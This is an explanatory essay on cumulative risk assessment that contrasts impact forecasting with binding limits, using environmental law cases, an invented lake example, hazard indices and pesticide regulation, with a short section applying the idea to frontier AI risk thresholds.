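# Predicting impacts or setting binding limits in cumulative risk assessment

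## What cumulative risk is, and two ways to assess it

Cumulative risk assessment deals with harm that builds up from many activities that are each tolerable alone. Most of the practice comes from environmental regulation, where officials often have to decide whether to allow another sewage outfall or road in a place that already has many. A cumulative effect is the combined effect of past, present and foreseeable activities on one thing people value, such as a lake, a herd or public safety. Cumulative risk is the chance that this combined effect will be seriously harmful.

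There are two broad ways to account for such an effect in a decision. An assessor can forecast it and give the forecast to someone who weighs it against the proposal's benefits. Or a regulator can set a total that nobody may exceed, before anyone makes a particular proposal. The two are often used together, and a limit is usually based on a forecast. They differ in when people make the hard judgement and in how easily the next applicant can reopen it.

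### What counts as a cumulative effect

The usual starting point is a definition from US law. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA) requires federal agencies to prepare a detailed statement on any major action that would significantly affect the environment. The Act also created the Council on Environmental Quality, an advisory body in the President's office. In 1978 the Council issued regulations for carrying out the Act, and in them defined a cumulative impact as the effect of the proposed action added to the effects of other past, present and reasonably foreseeable future actions, no matter who takes them. A second sentence of the definition, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Cumulative impact* (2010), covers "individually minor but collectively significant actions" that take place over time. So an agency planning a longer runway has to count the bigger terminal and access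 roads that go with it, and any nearby private development that would add its own traffic.

The definition is still the clearest short statement of the idea, though it no longer has legal force. An interim rule removed the regulations in 2025, and the Council on Environmental Quality's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) made the removal final.

The Council on Environmental Quality's definition of cumulative impact starts from a project and adds the effects of other actions. Analysts do better to start from the affected resource, such as a lake or a herd, as the Council's own handbook for practitioners, *Considering Cumulative Effects Under the National Environmental Policy Act* (1997), recommends. The analyst identifies everything that affects that resource, whoever is responsible, and asks how much more it can withstand.

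The combined effect of several activities can equal the sum of their separate effects or exceed it. When irrigation, household taps and industrial cooling draw on one aquifer, the total withdrawal is the sum of the three. But nutrients and heated water in the same river can together cause an algal bloom that removes more oxygen than the two would remove separately. According to the geographers Spaling and Smit in *Cumulative Environmental Change* (1993), effects accumulate over time when disturbances arrive faster than the system recovers from each one, and over space when disturbances are closer together than the distance the system needs to disperse them.

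### Why reviewing one project at a time misses it

Between 1950 and 1970 the coasts of Connecticut and Massachusetts lost almost half their marshland. Odum (1982), in *Environmental Degradation and the Tyranny of Small Decisions*, pointed out that people converted hundreds of small tracts one by one, and that no authority ever had to decide whether to keep the marshes. Odum took the phrase "tyranny of small decisions" from the economist Alfred Kahn, whose example was the loss of passenger trains in Ithaca, New York. Most residents would have preferred to keep the trains, but they lost them through their separate choices to drive, fly or take the bus.

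Formal review of each project should prevent cumulative harm, but it often doesn't, in large part because of what reviewers compare the project with. A reviewer who compares a project's impact with the impacts already there will nearly always conclude that it is small, and each new project will look smaller as the damage accumulates.

In *Kings County Farm Bureau v. City of Hanford* (1990), the California Court of Appeal reviewed the environmental report for a proposed coal-fired power plant at Hanford, in the San Joaquin Valley. The report estimated that the plant would lower groundwater by an average of 0.7 feet a year. The consultants called this insignificant, partly because water levels in the area commonly varied by ten feet or more from year to year. But unlike those swings, a steady decline accumulates, and it would reach 14 feet over the plant's 20-year life. The report also concluded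 that the combined water demand of other energy projects in the valley would do no significant harm, without listing those projects or estimating how much water they would use. The court held that nobody could tell whether the effect was significant without knowing the combined volume.

Other California judges objected to dismissing a project's contribution because it was relatively small. In an opinion published by the Environmental Law Reporter (1992), the court faulted a report on an incinerator whose emissions were minor compared with the total in the air basin. The report's preparers had not considered whether those emissions might still be significant, given how serious the basin's pollution already was. According to the planning newsletter CP&DR, an appellate court struck down state rules that had let agencies dismiss a project's share of a cumulative effect as "de minimis", or too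 small to study further.

Spaling and Smit observed that assessors commonly draw boundaries around the project's site and working life, which excludes slow processes and effects from elsewhere. The review also tends to start after someone has decided to build. Some contributors to cumulative change, such as farming, were generally exempt from review, although the small daily choices of thousands of farmers can change a region's soil and water considerably.

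Many agencies may also make decisions that affect the same place. The Council on Environmental Quality repeated an estimate that the decisions of more than 400 agencies may affect a single mile of the San Francisco Bay delta. The Council counted about 45,000 short environmental assessments by federal agencies in a typical year and only 450 full impact statements, so most small increments received the less thorough review. It cited a study of 89 short assessments from the first half of 1992, of which only 35 mentioned cumulative effects. Nearly half of those 35 gave no evidence for their conclusions. These figures are old and measure what agencies wrote, not the actual effects, but an agency that never mentions cumulative effects is unlikely to be controlling them.

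### Forecasts, triggers, limits and response thresholds

A forecast is an estimate of what will happen if an activity goes ahead. NEPA takes an almost purely forecast-based approach. The Council on Environmental Quality reads the Act as requiring agencies only to consider the effects of what they propose, not to achieve particular results. The Council's handbook breaks a cumulative assessment into eleven steps, from choosing the issues to monitoring the results, but none of them obliges the agency to protect anything. An agency can publish a prediction that a project will destroy a lake and still approve the project. California's law is more demanding, since agencies there should adopt feasible ways of reducing the damage. But the California Court of Appeal confirmed in the Hanford case that they may approve a project with significant effects if economic or social considerations make the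 alternatives infeasible.

The word "threshold" is used loosely in this field. Broadly, it means any value set in advance for comparison with a measurement. One type is a trigger, which obliges somebody to respond in a stated way when it is crossed, for instance by sampling the water more often or installing better treatment, though the activity itself may well continue. A binding limit is a stricter type, because nobody may cross it, whatever the expected benefits.

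A response threshold is a point in nature or society at which a small extra pressure produces a sharp change. Its position does not depend on any limit a regulator sets. People often confuse response thresholds with legal ones, and the official literature has added to the confusion. The Council on Environmental Quality described thresholds in one passage as "levels of stress beyond which the desired condition degrades", and in another gave regulatory standards as an example of them. A lake within its legal limit is safe only if that limit is on the right side of the lake's response threshold, but the shared name makes it easy to assume that meeting the legal limit is enough.

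### A lake and ten proposals

An invented example illustrates the differences. A clear lake receives 60 tonnes a year of phosphorus, a nutrient in sewage and fertiliser that feeds algae. At 100 tonnes a year, algae take over and the water turns murky, and cutting the load back a little will not restore the lake. Ten developers apply, one after another, to build projects that would each add 6 tonnes a year.

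| Proposal | Load before (tonnes a year) | Increase on the load of the day | Share of the room left below 100 | Load after (tonnes a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60 | 10% | 15% | 66 |
| Second | 66 | 9.1% | 17.6% | 72 |
| Third | 72 | 8.3% | 21.4% | 78 |
| Fourth | 78 | 7.7% | 27.3% | 84 |
| Fifth | 84 | 7.1% | 37.5% | 90 |
| Sixth | 90 | 6.7% | 60% | 96 |
| Seventh | 96 | 6.25% | 150% | 102 |

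Each proposal looks smaller than the last when measured as a percentage of the current load. The first adds 10% and the seventh only 6.25%, yet the seventh takes the total to 102 and the lake turns. An authority that closely examined only increases above 7% would examine the first five proposals but not the last two, which bring the lake close to the point where it turns and then past it. The fourth column shows the danger properly because it compares each proposal with the load the lake can still take before it turns. Filling in that column requires knowing where that point is.

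Suppose the authority relies on forecasts. The assessor adds up all ten proposals at the start, gets 120 tonnes, and reports that the lake will no longer be clear if they all go ahead. The authority might then stop after the sixth, at 96 tonnes, but the method also allows it to approve all ten if it decides that the jobs are worth more to the district than clear water.

Suppose instead that the authority has set a binding limit of 90 tonnes, ten below the point where it believes the lake turns. Under this limit, it approves the first five proposals and refuses the sixth. The sixth developer has a fair complaint, since her 6 tonnes would bring the load to 96 and, if the authority is right about the lake, do no damage. She is refused because of the safety margin, but also because she was sixth in the queue, since a limit on the total does not determine how the permitted load is shared among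 developers.

A trigger would fall in between. If the authority had to survey the lake again whenever the load passed 75 tonnes, the third proposal would set off a new survey. The trigger would not itself block any proposal, but the survey might change the authority's mind about the fourth.

### Two kinds of checking

This assumes that the lake turns at 100 tonnes. If it turns at 80, the authority with the limit of 90 approves the first three proposals, which bring the load to 78, and then the fourth, which brings it to 84. The lake is lost even though every developer has kept to the rules and the load is still 6 tonnes below the limit.

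Checking compliance means finding out whether people have respected a binding limit. In the example, an inspector adds up the tonnes of phosphorus and compares the total with 90. That can be laborious, particularly where the phosphorus washes off fields instead of passing through a pipe, but the question has a definite answer. Checking the level means finding out whether the limit would prevent the harm it was set to prevent if everyone respected it. For that, the inspector needs to know how much phosphorus it takes for the lake to turn, which she can't work out by adding up the tonnes.

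The right level for a limit is hard to check, even while the lake stays clear. A lake that is clear at 90 tonnes might turn at 91 or at 200. If it would turn only at 200, the limit has kept out five harmless developments, but nobody sees the evidence while the limit holds. A limit set too high does get noticed, but usually only after the damage. Scientists can narrow the range by comparing similar lakes or modelling how algae respond, and a cautious authority can leave a wider margin, but the right level remains uncertain.

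Forecasts have the same problem. An assessor who also believed the figure of 100 would have told the authority that the fourth proposal was safe. But the forecast-based approach reassesses the risk each time. If the third development had already clouded the water, the next assessment could take that into account, whereas a fixed limit stays at 90 until someone amends it. Reassessing each time also lets a developer submit an estimate that favours its own proposal.

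### Why the same choice arises for frontier AI

A frontier AI framework is a developer's published policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its most capable models, such as help with building biological weapons. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all had one by late 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025). Here people value public safety, and the proposals are successive models from competing firms. A developer can estimate how much danger each new model would add and then decide, or it can commit to a limit beforehand. That limit might be a level of model ability or, more directly, a stated amount of risk, as Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung put it in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024). The load of the day has a counterpart in marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds compared with a chosen baseline.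 Marginal risk is attractive because catastrophes are rare, which makes a model's absolute risk difficult to quantify, as GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* notes. But *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns that if the baseline includes the most dangerous models already available, every release can look incrementally safe while the total risk climbs to an unacceptable level. It also finds that developers are inconsistent in specifying which baseline they use.

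## The case for forecasting impacts

Supporters of forecast-based assessment think officials should judge each proposal by its effects on a particular place, in combination with everything else affecting that place. Whether this is realistic depends on how assessors do the work. Assessors follow similar steps in the United States and Canada, which produced most of the early guidance.

### How an assessor builds the forecast

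The Council on Environmental Quality illustrates part of the procedure with a power plant proposed on a trout stream, upstream of where the trout spawn. A mine already operates in the area, loggers plan to start work there, and there is farmland nearby.

The assessor first chooses what to protect, here the trout, which Canadian practitioners call a valued component. The Council advises a short list of things that bear on the decision, because a long one tends to produce shallow analysis. Under the Government of Canada's *Technical Guidance for Assessing Cumulative Environmental Effects* (2018), the assessor generally starts with whatever the project would still affect, even slightly, after the developer has taken steps to reduce the damage.

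Next the assessor sets boundaries in space. She works out the area the power plant would affect, lists the resources inside it, and extends the study to the whole area those resources occupy. One project may need several boundaries. The *Pebble Project Final Environmental Impact Statement* (2020), for a proposed mine in Alaska, covers land mammals within ten miles of the mine site, but harbour seals in Iliamna Lake only within a mile of the ferry and pipeline routes. A guide for practitioners, *Principles and Steps of CEA* (2001), suggests setting the boundary where effects become insignificant, for instance where they fall within natural variation. That rule needs care, because the consultants at Hanford used similar reasoning to dismiss a steady fall in groundwater.

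Boundaries in time are harder to set. How far back an assessor looks often depends on what records exist, and she may have to describe the past in words instead of numbers. She would normally look ahead for as long as the project itself has significant effects, but she has to look further if weak effects remain after that and can combine with those of later projects.

The assessor next compares the proposal with a baseline. In US practice this is the "no-action alternative", which is what would happen if the agency did not go ahead. The Council also wants the baseline to include past damage where possible. If the mine had already killed half the trout, an assessor who started from today's numbers would treat a depleted stream as a normal one.

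The assessor then lists the other activities that affect the trout. The mine and the logging count because their effects reach the spawning area. The nearby farmland doesn't, because its sediment enters the stream below that point. There is more disagreement about which future projects to include. According to the Council, analysts commonly include only projects that already have funding or are under review themselves, which misses many early-stage projects. Including every idea that has been suggested would overstate the total. *Principles and Steps of CEA* offers a test drawn from US court cases, under which a project counts if, for example, a formal proposal is pending or somebody has already invested significant money in it. For the NorthMet mine, the Minnesota Department of Natural Resources and two federal agencies searched land-use plans, permit applications and lists of approved but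 unbuilt projects.

To trace cause and effect, the assessor links each activity to the valued component by a definite route. Once the mine is on the list, the assessor may have to add a route for chemical pollution as well as one for silt. This can become a large exercise. In a table the Council reproduced from the Castle Mountain mining project, federal officials listed 26 other activities against 12 environmental issues.

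An assessor can estimate the magnitude of cumulative impacts by adding up the separate effects, building a computer model or asking experts. *Characteristics of Effective CEA Methods* (2001) describes a scoring method in which experts rate each project's effect on each component, weight the components by importance, and adjust for interactions between each pair of projects. This gives a single score for any combination of projects, but the score depends heavily on the experts' judgement. A model can give firmer numbers, but it needs a lot of data and usually covers only one component. Most assessments therefore need several methods.

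The assessor must then judge whether the combined effect is significant. She might ask whether it would break a legal standard or exceed what the trout population can absorb, and whether the public is worried about it. If nobody knows how much the trout can absorb, the Council suggests comparing the combined effect with official goals for the area.

After that she compares alternatives, such as a smaller plant or a different site, and looks for changes that would reduce the damage. Finally, someone monitors the results. In Canada the follow-up programme must check whether the forecast was accurate and whether the protective measures worked. The steps do not always run in order because, as the Council on Environmental Quality points out, the assessor often discovers during the analysis that she had missed some resources or activities.

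### Why leave the decision open

One argument for forecasting impacts is that it obliges people to consider options. In the earlier lake example, five projects that each add 6 tonnes of phosphorus raise the load from 60 tonnes to 90. If better sewage treatment halved each addition, all ten projects could go ahead and the load would still be 90. A binding limit of 90 tonnes permits either outcome. An assessor who compares them shows the district that it could have twice as many projects with the same phosphorus load. In practice, assessors often omit part of this comparison. Senner (2008), in *Assessing the Sustainability of Project Alternatives*, observed that US assessments had largely failed to compare alternatives on sustainability.

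Forecasting also lets officials weigh a project's benefits. If the sixth developer, whom the limit kept out, had proposed a hospital, many people would think that decision was wrong. An official working from a forecast could approve the hospital, knowing that the lake would then be only 4 tonnes short of the point where it turns. But the other nine developers will also have benefits to point to, and if the official makes an exception for each of them, the lake will turn.

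A more practical argument is that nobody can set a sensible limit without some idea of how much the resource can take. *Characteristics of Effective CEA Methods* acknowledges that analysts can rarely measure this capacity and that the necessary regional data are often missing. A forecast can start from much less. The Government of Canada tells assessors not to drop a component for lack of data. They can borrow data from comparable places, commission new studies or reason from what is known, provided they record the uncertainty. The next assessor can then improve on the estimate. A rough forecast made this way at least shows readers how much is unknown, which makes it better than a limit that nobody can justify.

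The last argument for forecasting is that an official who answers to the public should decide how many lost jobs clear water is worth. A biologist can estimate how likely the lake is to turn cloudy, but that trade-off is not a biological question. Supporters want the official to decide it openly, with the estimate in front of her. The Council argued that even if she chooses the more damaging option, the analysis has informed the public and may influence later decisions.

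Paterson (2026), in *After Cumulative Effects*, applies the same reasoning to harms that the deciding agency has no power to prevent. His example is Keystone XL, a proposed pipeline to carry crude oil from Canada's tar sands into the United States. The State Department had authority only over the border crossing. A study of the pipeline's direct effects would have counted little more than the emissions from building it and running its pumps. In 2014 the Department published an estimate that extracting, refining and burning the oil would emit roughly 147 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year. That was a gross figure, and some of the oil might have travelled by rail without the pipeline, so the Department also studied the oil market to see how much difference the pipeline would make. Paterson argues that the public needed this information whether or not the Department could regulate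 the oil industry. Since a Supreme Court ruling in 2025, US agencies may leave such effects out.

The argument from accountability depends on someone connecting the forecast to a decision, which often doesn't happen. *Safeguarding marine protected areas from cumulative effects* examined 35 projects that set out methods for assessing cumulative effects at sea. Thirty included a way of estimating the effects, but only six included a step for making decisions.

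### Six projects where the forecast may have mattered

Forecasts would protect nothing if officials always ignored them. The 2026 preprint *Cumulative Effects as a Decision‑Forcing Analysis* examines whether cumulative assessment has changed the outcomes of real projects. It covers six US federal infrastructure and resource projects between 1962 and 2025, all large and contested, with cumulative effects that far exceeded the direct ones.

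Nobody can rerun a decision without the analysis, so the preprint examines the analysis's influence in three ways. It compares each project's direct effects with those of similar approved projects, to see whether a reviewer who looked only at direct effects would have approved it. It searches impact statements, official decisions and court opinions for signs that the cumulative findings influenced the result. It also tracks what happened after each decision, to see whether the predicted harm occurred or people avoided it.

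In all six cases, the direct effects resembled those of projects that had received federal approval. In five, the cumulative analysis gave grounds for refusing, cancelling or substantially restricting the project. The findings concerned, for example, contamination across a whole watershed and the further development a project would bring. In the sixth case, nobody carried out a cumulative analysis, and the project contributed to damage across a river basin that was extremely expensive to repair. The preprint concludes that cumulative analysis was necessary but not sufficient to prevent large-scale harm from projects of this kind.

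The comparison with approved projects is the most persuasive part of the case. If regulators had accepted similar direct effects elsewhere, a narrower review would have given them little reason to refuse. It is harder to show that the cumulative findings caused the refusals. Officials or judges cited the findings in some cases, but in others the link is an inference. Contested projects also attract lawsuits and political opposition, and an official who wants to refuse a project for other reasons may welcome a scientific justification. The sixth case shows what can happen without a forecast, but it does not show that anyone would have acted on one.

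The bigger limitation is the choice of cases, because cumulative analysis had an unusually good chance of making a difference to these projects. The sample contains no project that officials approved unchanged after reading a thorough cumulative forecast, so we can't use it to estimate how common that is. The six cases show that a forecast can help stop a project even without a binding limit on the total, but they provide very little evidence about the thousands of minor approvals that cause most cumulative damage.

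### When the developer writes the forecast

The main objection to forecasting is that the person making the forecast often wants a particular answer. In the Canadian federal system, the developer prepares the impact statement. The B.C. government's *Cumulative Effects Analysis Guidance for Qualified Environmental Professionals* is written for people who prepare applications for smaller projects, so that analysis also comes from the applicant's side. Blakley and Russell (2019) noted in *Trends, Issues and Insights in Cumulative Effects Assessment* that people often treat the assessment as one more hurdle to approval.

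A developer can get a favourable result without falsifying anything, by drawing the study boundary closer, choosing a more recent baseline, leaving out a neighbour's project as too speculative, or being optimistic about its own protective measures. Canadian assessors generally start with the effects that remain after those measures, so a developer that claims to have eliminated an effect may avoid a cumulative study of it. Each choice can look reasonable by itself, and only an audit of forecasts against results would show how much the choices favour the developer.

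One reply is that independent review can improve a forecast. State coastal managers told federal auditors that the impact statement for a highway expansion had overlooked the growth the road would bring, which would have exceeded the state's planning limits by 100%. The Environmental Protection Agency and campaign groups criticised the State Department's draft on the Keystone XL pipeline for underestimating emissions. In 2018 a federal judge ordered the Department to assess the pipeline together with another, Alberta Clipper, and it published the additional analysis the following year.

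But a reviewer usually starts from the applicant's document and data, and may not notice what is missing. Judges are a limited check too, since US law only requires agencies to consider the effects. In *Recent NEPA Case Law (2025)*, Danko, Hernandez and Wagner counted 32 appeals court rulings on environmental reviews that year. Agencies won 22 of them outright, but that does not mean their forecasts were right.

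A more thorough remedy is to have a public body assess the whole region before developers apply. Blakley and Russell reviewed 171 papers and found strong calls for this. Some evidence suggests that regional assessment produces better work. *Cumulative effects analysis to inform public land management in the United States* (2025) compared the Bureau of Land Management's studies of individual sites with the broader studies underlying them, and found the broader ones more often contained the elements of a proper cumulative analysis. However, the developer still writes the study of its own project and can argue that the regional findings don't apply.

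Another reply is scenario analysis, in which the assessor examines several possible futures instead of giving one estimate. The Council recommends it when analysts are unsure which future projects to include. According to *Regional Assessments Under the Canadian Impact Assessment Act*, the committee that assessed exploratory drilling off Newfoundland and Labrador modelled drilling scenarios for 2020 to 2028 and mapped them against other activities and sensitive areas.

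The lake example shows why this is useful. Suppose the first three projects have brought the load to 78 tonnes, and nobody knows how many of the other seven developers will raise the money to build.

| Further projects built | Load without extra treatment (tonnes a year) | Load if treatment halves each new addition (tonnes a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 90 | 84 |
| Four | 102 | 90 |
| Seven | 120 | 99 |

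If the lake turns cloudy at 100 tonnes, treatment keeps it clear however many developers build, so the authority can require treatment without guessing how many will. A developer can no longer win approval by assuming that few others will follow. But if the lake turns cloudy at 80 tonnes, every figure in the table exceeds that limit, even with treatment. A developer could leave out that possibility and still look thorough by presenting three scenarios. Whoever chooses the scenarios still controls the range of answers, unless a regulator insists on a worst case and checks that it really is one.

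The third reply is adaptive management, in which the authority approves a project on the understanding that it will revise its decision if monitoring shows the forecast was wrong. An optimistic forecast is then less useful to the developer, since the measurements will eventually show the error. Adaptive management requires someone to choose indicators and collect data regularly, and an authority that is able and willing to change the project afterwards. By then the developer will have spent its money. If the developer also does the monitoring, it has as much reason to report optimistic measurements as it had to make an optimistic forecast.

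Adaptive management also depends on damage appearing early enough to correct. Some effects take years to appear, and some outlast the project that caused them, as when acid continues to drain from a closed mine. A lake near its response threshold may look healthy in one survey and be full of algae by the next, when a small correction is no longer enough.

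## The case for binding limits

An authority that relies on adaptive management corrects its decisions only after damage is apparent. Supporters of binding limits would rather set the total allowable impact before damage occurs and while no developer is waiting for a decision. Regulators have long set such limits for pollutants in air and water, but they have much less experience setting them for wildlife and habitat.

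### How regulators build a limit

The first step in setting a limit is to choose an indicator, the thing to measure. In *Cumulative Effects Assessment and Management for Northeast British Columbia*, the consultants Antoniuk and Ainslie (2003) distinguish limits on outcomes, such as a minimum of 1,800 moose in a district, from limits on inputs, such as a maximum length of road. They prefer outcome limits because hunting, logging and traffic can all shrink a herd, and limiting one doesn't stop the others from increasing. They use input limits only where nobody can define the outcome in practice. Input limits are also easier to apply to a developer, because an official can refuse permission for a road but has no such direct control over the number of moose.

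The indicator also has to be precise. The legal scholar Nelson (2025) warns in *Conceptualization* that a law to protect "air quality" leaves officials free to decide which pollutants count. A limit on fine particles avoids that problem but does not cover ozone.

Next, scientists estimate how harm rises with pressure. For an air pollutant, they might plot the growth of a sensitive lichen against the pollutant's concentration and look for the lowest concentration that slows growth. The answer depends partly on the length of exposure and the pollutant's chemical form. For wildlife, the curve may have no obvious break. Elk use an area less as road density increases, but no single density separates good habitat from bad, so the regulator has to choose one. Antoniuk and Ainslie list one recommendation for grizzly bears that would keep habitat at least 80% effective, after allowing for the areas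 bears avoid because of people. Its author assumed that one kilometre of road per square kilometre would leave habitat 80% effective, and so converted the habitat goal into a limit on road density.

Somebody then has to decide how much harm is acceptable. Alberta's Clean Air Strategic Alliance set its critical threshold for acid pollution at a 95% level of protection, which accepts that about 5% of ecosystems may receive more acid than they can tolerate. Whether that loss is acceptable is a value judgment, like the choice between jobs and clear water.

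The regulator usually applies a safety margin as well. The Agency for Toxic Substances and Disease Registry (ATSDR), a US federal health agency, describes how the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did this for diesel exhaust. To find a concentration that people could breathe for a lifetime without appreciable risk, the EPA started from 0.46 milligrams per cubic metre, a level at which rats showed no harmful lung inflammation, and converted it to an equivalent for humans. It then divided by 3 for remaining differences between the species, and by 10 because some people are more sensitive than others. The result was 5 micrograms per cubic metre, roughly a ninetieth of what the rats had breathed. The 3 and the 10 are conventional round figures used in place of missing measurements.

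The last step is to divide what remains among the users. Duinker and Greig (2006), in *The Impotence of Cumulative Effects Assessment in Canada*, imagine a stream from which people can take up to 70% of the flow without harming the fish. One project would take 40% and another 35%, for a total of 75%. If the authority sets a limit of 70%, it has to reduce the planned withdrawals by 5% of the flow.

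| Way of sharing the 70% | First project | Second project |
|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 40% | 30% |
| Equal shares | 35% | 35% |
| Same proportional cut for both | 37.3% | 32.7% |

The fish do equally well under all of these, so the choice can't be made on biological grounds. The authority could also auction the water, which would favour whichever project could pay most. The choice is harder where existing users already take too much, because somebody has to give up water they have come to depend on. For such cases, Antoniuk and Ainslie suggest a series of falling targets to reduce the pressure over time.

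### Warnings below the limit

Antoniuk and Ainslie recommend tiered thresholds because a single threshold provides no warning before it is reached. Regulators first developed the tiered approach for acid air pollution.

| Tier | What it marks | What happens when the load reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Cautionary | The point at which the authority needs better local data | Monitoring of the specific problem begins |
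| Target | A politically chosen goal, ideally below the critical tier | More monitoring and research, cleaner technology on a voluntary basis, stronger protection measures |
| Critical | The most stress the ecosystem can bear continuously without long-term harm, at the chosen level of protection | Mandatory measures, such as new equipment, charges on emissions or restrictions on activity |

Alberta set its target at about 90% of the critical load, the same margin as in the lake example.

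The cautionary and target tiers are triggers. The critical tier is closer to a binding limit, but it is binding only if the mandatory measures keep the load below it. A charge on emissions, for example, might slow the increase in load without stopping it.

The Alliance added the cautionary tier so that officials would have enough local data to check the scientists' predictions for the other two tiers. This partly answers the complaint that nobody knows enough to set a limit, because the authority can start with a provisional figure and revise it as it collects better evidence. But this only works if the monitoring produces an answer before new projects make it too late to revise the figure.

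### Adding up different chemicals

A limit on the total is simple when everyone discharges the same substance. With several chemicals of different strengths, adding up the weights would be meaningless, because a microgram of one may do as much harm as ten of another. Toxicologists get round this with the hazard index. They divide a person's exposure to each chemical by its reference dose, which is the daily amount that a person could take in for a lifetime without appreciable risk, and add up the fractions:

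Hazard index = (exposure 1 ÷ reference dose 1) + (exposure 2 ÷ reference dose 2) + … + (exposure n ÷ reference dose n)

The total should be no more than 1. In this invented example, the amounts are in micrograms per kilogram of body weight per day.

| Chemical | Exposure | Reference dose | Exposure ÷ reference dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 10 | 0.4 |
| B | 2 | 5 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
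| Total | | | 1.2 |

Each chemical passes on its own, at 40% of its reference dose, but the three together have an index of 1.2, which is over the limit of 1. A regulator could bring the index down to 1 by cutting all three exposures by a sixth or by halving only one. The index does not determine which manufacturer should make the cut.

An index of 1.2 does not mean people will fall ill, because each reference dose includes a safety margin. The sum also depends on dose addition, the assumption that the chemicals behave like stronger or weaker doses of one substance. ATSDR considers this assumption most appropriate for chemicals that cause the same effect by the same mechanism. If the chemicals make each other more toxic, the index will understate the danger.

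The same hazard index can serve as a trigger for further study or as a binding limit. *Risk Characterization*, a set of teaching slides from the University of Texas at Austin, calls for a closer look at the individual chemicals when the index is above 1. The EPA (2024) made a hazard index of 1 a legal maximum for drinking water containing two or more of four PFAS, a family of long-lasting industrial chemicals. The calculation was the same, but a water company with a result above 1 had to do more than study it.

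### The pesticide "risk cup"

The Food Quality Protection Act of 1996 brought this kind of sum into US pesticide law. According to the IWG, an industry group, the Act replaced a "risk-benefit" standard for pesticides on food with "reasonable certainty of no harm". Regulators could no longer simply weigh a pesticide's value to farmers against the risk to people who ate the crop.

The EPA explained the new approach by comparing a pesticide's reference dose to a full cup. Before the Act, only residues in food counted towards filling the cup. Now the EPA had to add exposure from drinking water and from use around the home. The EPA's *Executive Summary* explains that the agency also had to consider the combined effects of substances with "a common mechanism of toxicity". The Act called for an additional tenfold margin of safety for infants and children, which the EPA's *Revised OP Cumulative Risk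 Assessment* (2002) discusses at length.

The agency started with the organophosphates, insecticides that attack the nervous systems of both insects and people. Fenske (1999), in *Organophosphates and the Risk Cup*, reported the EPA's estimate that Americans took in about 80% of their pesticides through food and the rest through water and at home. He described the agency's task as keeping the cup from filling for at least 99.9% of the population. The remaining 0.1% was about 300,000 people, so setting this standard also meant deciding how much harm to accept.

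In 1999 the EPA restricted two of the most toxic organophosphates, methyl parathion and azinphos-methyl. Farmers had been using about six million pounds of the two a year. The agency ended some high-risk uses, but it considered azinphos-methyl critical for apples and let growers keep using it, at nine pounds an acre instead of twelve. The EPA therefore still considered benefits when it decided who would have to cut back.

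The EPA still needed forecasts. Congress had given it until August 2006 to review every existing limit on pesticide residues in food, as the EPA's *Organophosphorus Cumulative Risk Assessment* (2006) notes. For that review, according to the OECD, the agency combined monitoring data with probabilistic models of what people in different places and groups encountered in food, water and the home. The models estimated whether total exposure would stay within the allowed level. The EPA judged that its measures against organophosphates, from lower application rates to cancelled uses, substantially reduced the risks.

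### Why settle the total first

Duinker and Greig argue that project assessments in Canada are meant to protect the environment but in practice serve to get projects approved. A developer wants approval at the lowest cost, and the reviewers want to be sure that the project's own impact is acceptably small. Neither is responsible for the total impact of all projects. In the stream example, each assessor could truthfully report that their own project would do no harm, even though the two projects together would devastate the fish. Duinker and Greig thought this kind of cumulative assessment did more harm than good because it encouraged people to believe that somebody was managing the total impact.

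They based this on about two decades of work in the field, without a formal review of cases, and gave few examples. They did not call for a binding limit on everything. They mainly recommended that governments assess whole regions and write down their assumed thresholds.

Clarke Murray and colleagues, in *The insignificance of thresholds in EIA*, reviewed ten environmental impact assessments from British Columbia. Assessors had used numerical thresholds for fewer than 10% of the components they studied. When an effect exceeded a threshold, they always judged it insignificant. One reason they gave was that conditions had already passed the threshold before the project began. The sample is small, but it suggests that thresholds achieve little if assessors are free to dismiss the times when effects exceed them.

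That excuse is an extreme case of a more general problem with baselines. In a conference presentation, the consultant Horvath (2015) pointed out that Canadian assessors usually measure change from existing conditions, which they can observe. As with the depleted trout stream, this leaves out the harm that earlier projects did.

Suppose a herd of 1,000 caribou has fallen to 400. A proposed mine would reduce it to 385, and other planned projects would bring it down to 360. The mine would remove less than 4% of today's herd and all the projects together would remove 10%, but the total loss from the original herd would be 64%. Horvath recommends asking whether the herd would remain viable. If it needs 380 animals to sustain itself, the mine alone would leave it just above that number, and all the projects together would take it below. The assessor can work this out from today's count without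 reconstructing the herd's history.

Horvath proposed this as a better way to judge whether an effect is significant, but an official might still be free to approve the mine. A binding limit of 380 would remove that freedom. It would also stay at 380 however far the herd declined, whereas a baseline of existing conditions falls with the herd. Where the herd is already too small, Nelson recommends a restoration threshold, a level that conditions must recover to. A developer could then no longer defend further damage by arguing that the place was already spoiled.

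Supporters also value limits because they shift the burden of proof. Without a limit, whoever opposes a project usually has to show that it would do serious harm. Once the total has reached a limit, the developer has to find room, perhaps by paying another user to cut back, or persuade the authority to change the rule. Nelson describes a precautionary version in Nebraska, where pumping groundwater can drain connected rivers. Without waiting for proof of harm, a state agency can provisionally declare that users have already claimed all the water in an area. Default rules then apply while it investigates, and even if it finds water to spare, special rules remain for at least four years.

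Below the limit, however, the burden of proof can shift to anyone who thinks the limit is too high. Antoniuk and Ainslie note that regulators like thresholds partly because projects can go ahead without detailed review until the total load reaches them. Developers like this too, because it makes approval more predictable. But each new project then adds to the load with less scrutiny than it would have received under a careful forecast.

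### Who chooses the number

The most serious objection in principle is that a limit makes a political choice look like a scientific finding. A critical load in kilograms per hectare depends partly on somebody's decision that 95% protection is enough, but a developer may assume that a chemist discovered the number. Antoniuk and Ainslie call their target tier a "politically defined goal" and say that a regulator may choose the cut-off for acceptable habitat arbitrarily. Duinker and Greig quote Ziemer, who observed that a threshold is often just the point at which the public is alarmed enough to demand action.

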